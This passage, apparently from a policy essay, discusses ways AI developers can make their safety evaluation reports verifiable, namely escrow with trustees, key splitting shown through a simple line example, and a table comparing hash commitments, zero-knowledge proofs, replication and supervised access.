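With escrow, the developer gives the full record to a trustee, who must release it on a set date or after a set event. The record should include every transcript, grade and failed attack, and the random values used in any hash commitments. The developer publishes a hash of the whole deposit, and the trustee confirms that the deposit matches it. After the release, readers can compare the record with what the developer wrote at the time.

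Escrow can improve a report long before the transcripts are released, because a developer that expects outsiders to read them in three years has a good reason to describe them fairly now. The record would also survive if the company went bankrupt or deleted its own copy.

Existing arrangements only come close to this. Under the three state laws, the developer itself holds the redacted information and never has to release it. Anthropic likewise keeps the flaw reports whose hashes it has published.

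To avoid relying on one trustee, a developer can encrypt the record and split the key among three so that any two can recover it. Suppose the key is 7. The developer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each trustee one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points fix the line and therefore the key. A single point is no help, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a slightly different arithmetic.)

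A fixed release date doesn't suit passages such as instructions for a weapon. The trustees could review these passages before the release and keep some of them secret for longer, giving a public reason for each. They should also keep the encrypted file to themselves instead of posting it online, because nobody could take back a posted file if someone broke the encryption. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

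### Which doubt each method answers

A developer can combine the methods. For example, it can publish a hash of the finding before an institute repeats the test, so that everyone knows which version the institute checked.

| Method | Invention | Later alteration | Selective reporting | Bad grading | Overstated meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | No | Yes | Only if the developer commits to every test in advance | No | No |
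| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if a program can test the claim | Yes, if the proof is tied to a hash of the secret | No | Rules out miscounting, but not a bad rule | No |
| Proof of which model replied | Yes, for the tokens it covers | Mostly, but a shortened reply may pass | No | No | No |
| Confidential replication | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator checks the text against an earlier hash | Only with the complete logs | Yes, if the evaluator also uses its own standard | Partly, if the evaluator may comment on the conclusion |
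| Supervised access | Yes, if researchers can run the model | Yes, with an earlier hash | Only with the complete logs | Yes | Yes, if researchers may publish their disagreement |
| Harmless stand-in task | No | No | No | Partly, because the public can try the grading rule | No |
| Escrow | Partly, after release | Yes, after release | After release, if the deposit is complete | After release | After release |
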